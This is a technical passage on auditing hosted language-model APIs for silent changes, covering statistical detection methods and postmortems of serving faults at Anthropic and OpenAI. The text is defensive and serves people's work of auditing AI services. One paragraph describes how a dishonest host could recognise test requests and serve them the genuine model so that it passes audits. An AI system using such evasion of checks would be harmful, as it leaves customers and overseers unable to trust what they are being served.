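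All 500 numbers in the earlier test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that the models' usual answer had changed, but found no evidence that the models had lost ability.

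Chen and colleagues later tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The new test doesn't fully answer the objection, because the composites were drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so a model that called those numbers composite and the rest prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent such shortcuts.

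They agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product. GPT-4's average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step. When asked for code, the June version also added text around the program, so software that ran the output directly would have failed even if the code was correct. But OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated names, so the study is evidence of the effects of updates, not evidence that OpenAI updated models secretly.

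A model has changed if it gives different probabilities to the possible answers to the same requests. The change is a degradation if it lowers a measure of quality that the customer cares about, and a harm if it leaves someone worse off. Suppose a new version of the benefits office's model starts every answer with "Recommendation:". If the supplier's software can't read the new format and leaves the caseworker's screen blank, the system has degraded. If the resulting backlog delays payments, applicants are harmed. A new version could also cause harm without lowering average quality, for example by making fewer errors overall but wrongly refusing more disabled applicants.

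The prime numbers also illustrate the problem with a reference set in which every case has the same correct answer. If all 500 of the supplier's test applications deserved a grant, a model that recommended a grant every time would get a perfect score.

### Different answers under the same name

A hosted model changes most obviously when the host replaces its weights. A name ending in "latest" is usually meant to point to the newest version, but a host can also point an older name at another model. On 29 January 2026, the cloud company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which is about twice the size. The company's changelog recorded the switch, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, independently detected it from the model's answers.

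A host can also quantise the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and money but rounds the weights, so the probabilities of different answers shift a little.

Some hosts may send part of their traffic to a smaller model when they are busy. They can also change the sampling settings or the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents from 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the platform X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. New processors or serving software can change a model's output even when its weights stay the same, and faults in either can make the output worse, as Anthropic found in 2025.

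### What version pinning fixes and leaves open

Pinning a dated version lets the customer test a new release and switch when ready. But the customer can't directly check that the host keeps the pinned model unchanged, and the host's promise to do so doesn't necessarily cover the model's numerical precision or the serving software. The customer would have to ask the host about these or get them into the contract.

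How long a pinned version lasts depends on the developer's retirement policy. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down, where "deprecated" means that it has announced the model's retirement but still accepts requests. It notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has a further category, "legacy", for models that no longer receive updates and may be deprecated later. The notice period varies, as these examples from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and Anthropic's *Release Notes* show:

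| Model | Announcement | Retirement date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (two dated versions) | 13 August 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 70 days |
| codex-mini-latest | 17 November 2025 | 16 January 2026 | 60 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| gpt-image-1-mini | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 182 days |

One of the two Claude versions was dated 22 October 2024 and lasted exactly a year from that date. OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice before shutting down a preview model, according to the third-party guide *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*. A public office that needs three months to approve a software change should therefore avoid building on preview models and plan any pinned model's replacement before the shutdown notice arrives.

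### Why identical weights can give varying outputs

The simplest way to check for a change would be to send the same request again and see whether the answer is identical. This doesn't work, partly because most systems choose words at random on purpose. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token i a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

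P(i) = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j ÷ T)

T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while a temperature close to zero makes the software choose the highest-scoring token almost every time.

Answers can still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps only three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of such additions. Successive requests may also go to different processors. The effect is usually tiny, but if "grant" and "refuse" have almost the same score, it can change which word is chosen, and the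 rest of the explanation then follows from that choice.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two open-weight models on their own machines and compared the output with that of several hosts. They used 100 questions and always took the most likely token, but the outputs never matched exactly. A customer who treated every difference as a model change would constantly raise false alarms. The tests below instead compare distributions, meaning how often the model gives each kind of answer.

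### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two sources give the same distribution of answers to a set of prompts. One source is the current interface, and the other can be a trusted copy of the weights or the same interface at an earlier date. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they can only compare current answers with earlier ones, which they have to save before the model changes.

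In the standard version of the test, the customer collects ten answers per prompt from each source, for 25 prompts, and cuts each answer off at 50 tokens. The program scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. It then compares the two sources using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the drift statistic described earlier.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4% across a range of quantised and watermarked models. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also use answers about unrelated Wikipedia text to detect fine-tuning on computer code, which suggests that a customer may not need to know in advance which subject a change affects.

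Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting each host's service for one model as an endpoint. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. A single audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses as a conflict of interest that Liang, a co-author, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

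The 77.4% figure is too optimistic for 8-bit quantisation of small models. Cai and colleagues found that the test's power was below 20% for these models, even when every answer came from the quantised version. For a larger model, the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to a model's actions, comparing how often the model chooses each available tool in response to a fixed set of requests. If the benefits assistant could choose between a calculator and a database search, checking those choices might be more relevant than checking the wording of its explanations.

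### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether an interface and a reference model give the same distribution of answers, but it needs only one answer per prompt from the interface. However, the tester must run a trusted copy of the model, which limits the method to open-weight models.

The tester sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the interface and 100 times to the local copy. For every answer, the tester then uses the local copy to rank each token by how likely it was to come next. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made of expected words gets a low score.

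Next, the program ranks the interface's answer among the 100 local answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, that answer should be equally likely to land at any rank, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. A Cramér-von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. If too many fall near the top, for example, the interface is giving answers that would be unusual for the reference model.

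Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's statistical power over that range. For three models quantised to 4 bits, the average power was 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for model equality testing. For hidden prompts designed to disable a model's safety training, the average power was at least 0.86. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

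For 8-bit versions, the average was 0.05 to 0.13. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05 by raising alarms at random, so the method was almost useless for two of the three models, and model equality testing did little better.

A change in format can mislead a test. In one comparison on real services, model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, model equality testing flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

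### Log probability tracking and TinyChange

A text response contains only the tokens that the software selected. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its few most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use these to test whether an interface's distribution over the first token of an answer has changed.

The method sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests one token of output. It does this ten times for the baseline and ten times later. For each token in the responses' lists of candidates, the program averages the log probability in each group and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. It then averages these differences over all the tokens. If a token is missing from one response's list, the program gives it the lowest value in that list. The program computes the p-value by random reshuffling,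 as with MMD.

The prompt is unrelated to benefits or any other use of the model. The method still works because fine-tuning and quantisation usually change weights throughout the network, which tends to change the response to almost any input.

To measure how small a change it could detect, the team built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to them, each in graded amounts. The team applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the results below, the AUC measures how well each method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones.

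| Method | Average AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less able to detect LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights and so changes the model much less. Its overall advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the intervals overlap, but it costs far less. The cost estimates assume one response to each prompt every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, collecting ten new responses to a prompt takes ten hours, so a customer who wants to detect changes sooner has to send prompts more often, which costs a few dollars more.

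The team also monitored 189 real endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one for every 14 months of monitoring an endpoint. It flagged a change only when the difference between two successive days was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the causes. Two hosts declined to give details, and two didn't reply. At least one change looked trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed.

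### Prompts with two equally likely answers

The 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, introduces B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity using only the model's text output. B3IT looks for prompts on which the model's two or more most likely tokens are almost tied. At a temperature close to zero, a prompt with one clearly most likely token nearly always gets the same answer, so a small change to the weights usually has no visible effect. When two tokens are tied, even a tiny change can make the model choose the same one every time.

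To find such prompts, the program sends many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps the ones that get more than one answer. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to set a baseline. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answer frequencies with the baseline. Using several prompts is important because, when a prompt has two equally likely output tokens, all three answers will match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed.

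On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for a complete check every hour. Model equality testing had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

The team searched 131 commercial endpoints and found suitable prompts for 78% of them. In a separate trial, it checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to Ministral. It counted a change as lasting if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then differed clearly from it for at least four more. This rule excludes many false alarms caused by chance, but it delays the warning.

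### API-TAIL and legitimate differences in serving

These sensitive methods detect any systematic change, including ones that a customer may accept. For example, an honest host might use a different temperature or penalize repeated words, and its answers would then differ from those of a standard copy of the same model. To account for this, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answers could have come from the advertised model under at least one legitimate configuration. The alternative hypothesis is that the host secretly answers some requests with another model.

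The tester collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and runs the advertised model locally to score them. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For each answer, the program calculates

z = sum of (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ square root of the sum of the expected variances

where the sums run over the tokens in the answer. If the advertised model wrote the answer at the assumed temperature, z should usually be close to zero.

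The program then finds the temperature at which the z-scores of all 200 answers add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that a host's settings would cause across the whole batch. If the host used another model for some requests, a few answers should still stand out, so the program counts those with z above 3. It compares this count with simulated audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and raises an alarm only if the count is above the 95th percentile for every configuration. In the main tests, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

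Mei and colleagues tested this method on two open-weight models served through 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of the answers with those of cheaper or older models, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. Each audit incurred less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

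The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. When it came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. An old release with a similar style may therefore go unnoticed.

When the team required the two older text-based tests to accept the same range of configurations, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. This shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it has to tolerate normal differences between hosts. The team had adapted both tests to use at most 200 requests, so the original versions may still work in some cases.

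The customer also has to choose which settings and versions of the weights count as legitimate. Mei and colleagues counted repetition penalties as legitimate because real hosts use them. In one comparison, the model developer's own endpoint would have failed 27% of audits if these penalties had been left out. They also counted some 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the weights as legitimate. A customer who has paid for full precision would leave those versions out, so that they can trigger an alarm.

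### Hidden probabilities and special treatment of tests

The benefits office's supplier uses a closed hosted model, so it can't run API-TAIL or the rank-based test. Log probability tracking works only if the host returns log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20, some hosts returned five or one, and Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Mistral returned none. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could get them from 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. Access can also disappear, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked through OpenAI's own interface.

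Without log probabilities, the supplier can still use B3IT or model equality testing. B3IT can also fail if the model reasons before it answers and the interface hides that reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. Simpler checks are poor substitutes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text from full-precision and quantised models, but the classifiers were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Asking a model what it is usually reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name.

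All of these methods depend on the host treating test requests like any others. A dishonest host could recognise the letter "x" arriving every hour, or a question from a public benchmark, and send it to the genuine model while serving everyone else with a cheaper one. The host would then pass the test, however sensitive it was. Test requests are harder to recognise if they look ordinary. The supplier could, for example, send invented applications in the same format and at the same times as real ones. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to use natural prompts for this reason, but they did not try it against a host that knew how the method worked.

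Stronger guarantees require the host's help. A trusted execution environment uses secure hardware that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of throughput for one model under heavy load, which seems acceptable, but the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the host and a checker with the same model share a random seed, the number that determines the random choices, so the checker can compare the output more directly.

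### What to conclude from a detected change

A detected change is a reason to retest the model, but it doesn't show that the model is worse. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and distance explained only about 39% of the variation. Some pairs were far apart but had similar accuracy, often because both endpoints were almost always wrong but gave different wrong answers. The missing space on Hugging Face triggered a clear alarm even though the model's ability hadn't changed. A change that affects only foreign payslips could be serious for the office but barely alter the overall distribution.

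When a test signals a change, the supplier should first repeat it, because even a good test raises false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three a year if run weekly, and about 438 if run hourly. The supplier should also check that its own instructions and software haven't changed, and look in the host's release notes, such as OpenAI's *Changelog*, for an announcement.

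If the change is real, the supplier should rerun its 500 reference applications and compare each answer with the baseline. Suppose 20 recommendations have changed from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the change had not affected accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so this would be good evidence that accuracy on the reference set had fallen. Because answers vary between runs, the supplier should generate both sets again where it can. It should also examine the 20 new errors. If most are wrongful refusals, the office needs to know before the next 10,000 applications are processed.

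If the scores are about the same, the supplier can keep using the model, but it should save a new set of answers as the baseline for future tests. Otherwise the same change will keep setting off the alarm and could hide a later change.

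## Faults in serving and surrounding software and how to locate them

An AI system's answers can get worse while the model's weights stay the same. The host's software uses the weights to generate text, and the supplier's software controls what the model receives and what the caseworker sees. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that serve the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined quality measure and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The AIME gap is about three of the competition's 30 questions, and some hosts may have quantised the weights, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from software.

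In the benefits assistant, a fault could arise in any of these layers:

| Layer | What it does | What the office might see if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Serving hardware and sampling | Runs the model and picks each token | A stray foreign word or a garbled figure in the reasons |
| Default settings | Set the temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length | Thinner reasons after the host lowers a default |
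| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Fewer requests for evidence after someone adds a word limit |
| Conversation memory | Carries earlier steps into later requests | A request for a payslip that the applicant has already sent |
| Retrieved documents | Supply the benefit rules | Refusals under last year's income limit |
| Tools | Calculate and search | A wrong income when the currency tool times out |
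| Filters | Block or trim the output | No recommendation for applications that mention self-harm |

Serving software is complicated and changes quickly. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs. Such errors worsen the output without producing an error message. Of the 70 that developers had resolved, about 31% came from the program's general logic, a quarter from its version of the model, another quarter from low-level code for the chip, and 19% from rounding. One fault cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking in the wrong places. When asked to add up a food order, the faulty version replaced costs of $15, $3 and $2 with $15 three times and gave a total of $100 instead of $29. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a larger study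 of 929 bugs in five serving programs, over 35% of which caused problems such as wrong output or hanging rather than a crash.

Incorrect settings and formats cause similar problems. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post by Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, attributes many complaints about the model to wrong sampling settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how Kimi K2 failed to call tools properly on vLLM. Correcting the chat template, which arranges instructions, messages and tool descriptions into one text for the model, fixed the problem.

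### Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is one of the most detailed public accounts of such faults. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. So different software handles requests to the same model, depending on where the customer buys access.

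On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began to send about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to those servers. The misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

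About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

A separate mistake on 25 August affected servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made them give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI did not have this problem.

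The last fault involved the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. The model calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Parts of the program could then get different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. That exposed a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

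Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults, because users had not submitted them as feedback.

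Anthropic's first public explanation was incomplete. Willison (2025) quotes a status notice in which the company blamed an update of its serving software for 56.5 hours of lower quality in Claude Opus 4.1, up to 28 August. The later postmortem shows that Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September and that the other two faults were also active.

### Changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

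Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that other companies use to access the models directly.

One change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic notified users that they could switch back, but most kept the new default.

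Another change was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that later steps can draw on it. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn from then on. The model kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

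Finally, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't state how many evaluations it ran or the margin of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

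| Fault | Introduced | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix deployed from 4 September; complete on Anthropic's platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, later on Bedrock |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Wrong token selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |
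| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Length instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an outside analysis posted on GitHub by benvanik (2026), suggests that the decline began before any of the 2026 changes in this table. It covers 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an analysis with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Until 12 February, the model read 6.6 files for every edit it made. The ratio fell to 2.8 over the next three weeks and to 2.0 after 8 March. The estimated length of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February.

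Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning to users, so their saved logs no longer contained it. That can't explain the February figures, because the logs still held all the reasoning until early March. But Cherny also named a change on 9 February that Anthropic's postmortem leaves out. With Opus 4.6, the model began to set the length of its own reasoning.

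The analysis has weaknesses. Claude wrote it from the logs of a few related projects, and the user went from running one to three sessions at once in February to sometimes ten or more in March. One of its most striking figures is that a script for catching evasive phrases fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote the script in response to the problem, so the earlier zero means little. The logs are good evidence that the tool's behaviour changed in February, but weaker evidence of how much worse its work became.

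### What users noticed and internal tests missed

In 2025, some symptoms were easy to recognise, such as Thai characters in an English answer, and Anthropic has since added an automatic check for unexpected characters. Its general evaluations had been too noisy to reveal the problem, and it had not run them continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing went wrong.

In 2026, users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, forgot things, chose odd tools and used up their allowances too quickly. Anthropic's staff often used a different build from the public one. A deletion bug appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Code reviews and automated tests also missed it. An instruction about length got through because the evaluations were too narrow.

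In both years, several faults affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints together looked like random variation. Individual reports are therefore more useful than a count of complaints, if they include the time, the product version and an example.

Complaints can also have other causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of similar reports about its programming tool Codex, which found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Quality fell when the software repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more tools to Codex over time, and OpenAI's test results favoured simpler setups. A caseworker who reports that the assistant has got worse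 may likewise have begun to use it for harder cases.

### A diagnostic procedure for the benefits office

Developers of serving software often find faults by changing one thing at a time. Gu and colleagues found that developers switched settings on and off, or reduced the problem to a minimal example, in over 60% of the cases studied. In about half of the cases, they compared the output with that of another serving program. The benefits office can ask its supplier to do something similar with the 500 reference applications, in three runs on the same day.

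The direct run sends saved requests straight to the model, with the instructions, rules and extracted text unchanged from baseline. The supplier should state every setting in the request, because the host can change a default. The full run sends the original forms and attachments through the whole system and checks the recommendation on the caseworker's screen. The rollback run repeats the full run with the previous instructions, settings and software release. Before comparing the scores, someone has to confirm that the expected answers follow current law.

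| Direct run | Full run | Rollback run | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Worse | Normal | The supplier's latest changes |
| Normal | Worse | Worse | Parts that the rollback didn't restore, such as the scanner, the rule store or an outside tool |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The model or the host's serving software |
| Worse | Normal | Normal | Saved requests that no longer match the way the system calls the model |
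| Normal | Normal | Normal | Rare conditions, faults in a small share of requests, or a change in the applications |

Suppose the supplier releases an update with a new word limit and a new program for reading scans. Before the update, the system got 465 of the 500 applications right. Afterward it gets 440 right in the full run and 466 in the rollback run, while the direct run gets 464, about the same as its own baseline. The update is therefore the likely cause. The supplier adds each part to the old configuration separately and gets 441 with the word limit and 465 with the new scan reader, so it should withdraw the word limit. If neither part had lowered the score alone, the supplier would have to test them together. Anthropic's length instruction, for example, reduced performance in combination with other prompt changes.

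The outdated income limit described earlier would produce the second pattern in the table, because a rollback would leave the old rules in the store.

If all three runs are worse, the supplier still can't tell whether the weights or the serving software changed. The black-box tests for model changes have the same limitation. If another cloud platform offers the same dated version, the supplier can repeat the direct run there. In late August 2025, a customer who compared Anthropic's own interface with Vertex AI might have found a difference that pointed to a serving fault. But platforms can differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the supplier needs an earlier comparison between them. Also, 500 cases may be too few to confirm a drop of three points.

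### Logs for tracing a fault

To reconstruct a bad recommendation, the supplier needs a record of what happened at each layer. For each application, the log should contain:

- the time, the software release and the version of the instructions;
- the model name requested, the model name returned, the platform, and the host's request or session identifier;
- every setting sent with the request, including reasoning effort and maximum length;
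- the text extracted from the scans, and the edition of each rule that the software retrieved;
- any earlier messages or summaries that the software included;
- each tool call with its result, including errors and timeouts;
- the model's raw answer, any action by the filter, the text on the caseworker's screen and the final decision.

The raw answer and the text shown on screen have to be recorded separately, or the supplier can't tell a bad answer from a good one that was cut off on screen. The host's identifier matters because the supplier can't see which machine handled a request. Tibo describes how OpenAI linked feedback to the exact hardware that produced an answer. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users are advised to reproduce the problem in a new conversation and send the session identifier with examples.

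While a fault is active, customers can't count on the host to tell them the symptoms or cause. Eight minutes into an incident on 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected interfaces but gave neither.

These logs would hold medical letters, bank statements and family details. The office could limit access, delete most complete records after a short period and keep those of disputed cases for longer. If the office may not send a real application to the host, the supplier can try to reproduce the fault with an invented one. Anthropic's experience suggests that such limits will sometimes delay a diagnosis, and a public office may reasonably accept that delay.

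### Faults that the procedure misses

A fault that affects few requests may hardly change the score. If the host misroutes 0.8% of requests, about four of the 500 reference applications will go to the wrong server. Even if all four answers are wrong, the score falls by only 0.8 points, yet 80 real applications a week are misrouted. At 16%, about 80 of the 500 would be affected, which should be easier to see, but only if the supplier runs the test while the rate is that high. The worst hour in 2025 fell on a Sunday, so a test every Monday would have missed it. The supplier should spread the test over different times and separate sessions, since all the requests in one session may go to the same server.

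A reference set can also miss faults that occur only under rare conditions. One that starts a new conversation for each application would never have triggered the deletion bug. If caseworkers can ask the assistant follow-up questions, some tests should pause for more than an hour and then continue. Others could use very long attachments or deliberately make a tool fail. The supplier will still not think of every condition, and a bug that disappears when someone turns on debugging tools may not show up in a test at all.

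Live logs can help with both problems. The supplier could compare how often caseworkers override the assistant across hours of operation, software releases, platforms and document types. OpenAI similarly compared hourly user retention for Codex across models, software versions, operating systems, server clusters and hardware. That analysis gave some support to its test results for the older machines, and OpenAI then removed those machines. With dozens of such comparisons, some groups will look worse by chance, so the supplier should confirm any suspicious result on new cases.

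### Company postmortems as evidence

A postmortem can establish details that outsiders have almost no way to find out, such as which line of an instruction changed or which servers received the wrong requests. Anthropic's accounts are fairly credible on these points because they give specific dates and mechanisms and include embarrassing mistakes. They show that such faults happen at a leading developer and can last for weeks, but not how common the faults are, because companies choose which incidents to write up. The best-known accounts, including OpenAI's of the overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, also followed public complaints.

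Collections of incidents have a similar bias. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents by the layer that failed and found that 53% had set off no alert. Many came from court documents and regulatory filings, where minor failures rarely appear. All four infrastructure failures set off alerts, and Bajaj concludes that ordinary error-rate monitoring is enough to detect such failures promptly. Anthropic's 2025 faults are strong counterexamples, because the servers kept returning answers and nothing counted them as errors.

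The company also decides which changes count as faults. Anthropic's 2026 account omits the February change that Cherny had named. InfoQ notes that the account also omits a complaint that Claude Code passes more work to the cheaper Haiku model than users expect. InfoQ also reports one user's finding that length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Neither postmortem estimates how much faulty work users accepted or how much harm it caused them.

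Motives are even harder to check. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. Both explanations could be true, since two of the three changes were meant to reduce waiting or processing. Willison (2026) read the postmortem as confirmation that the complaints were justified and that the models were not to blame. The second conclusion rests on Anthropic's word, because no outsider has examined its servers.

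Even a thorough internal investigation can miss a fault. From October 2025, Codex removed settings that other programs use to find certain software libraries, so some programs it ran fell back on much slower methods. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Fitch, a user, found the fault by running the same command inside and outside Codex. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch writes that OpenAI's investigators missed it because Codex removed the settings before their diagnostic tools started. OpenAI released a fix in January 2026, more than two months after publishing its own report.

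Postmortems also come too late to protect the people affected. Anthropic published its 2026 postmortem about seven weeks after the first of the three changes. In that time, the benefits office would have processed about 70,000 applications.

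## Signs that harm is emerging

Average accuracy gives the benefits office a quicker warning than a company postmortem, but it can rise while some people become worse off. Suppose a new model version cuts the assistant's errors from 650 to 550 a week but also counts disability payments as earnings. Among the 400 weekly applicants who receive these payments, wrongful recommendations to refuse rise from 20 to 60 as a result. A dashboard that displays only accuracy would show an improvement of one percentage point.

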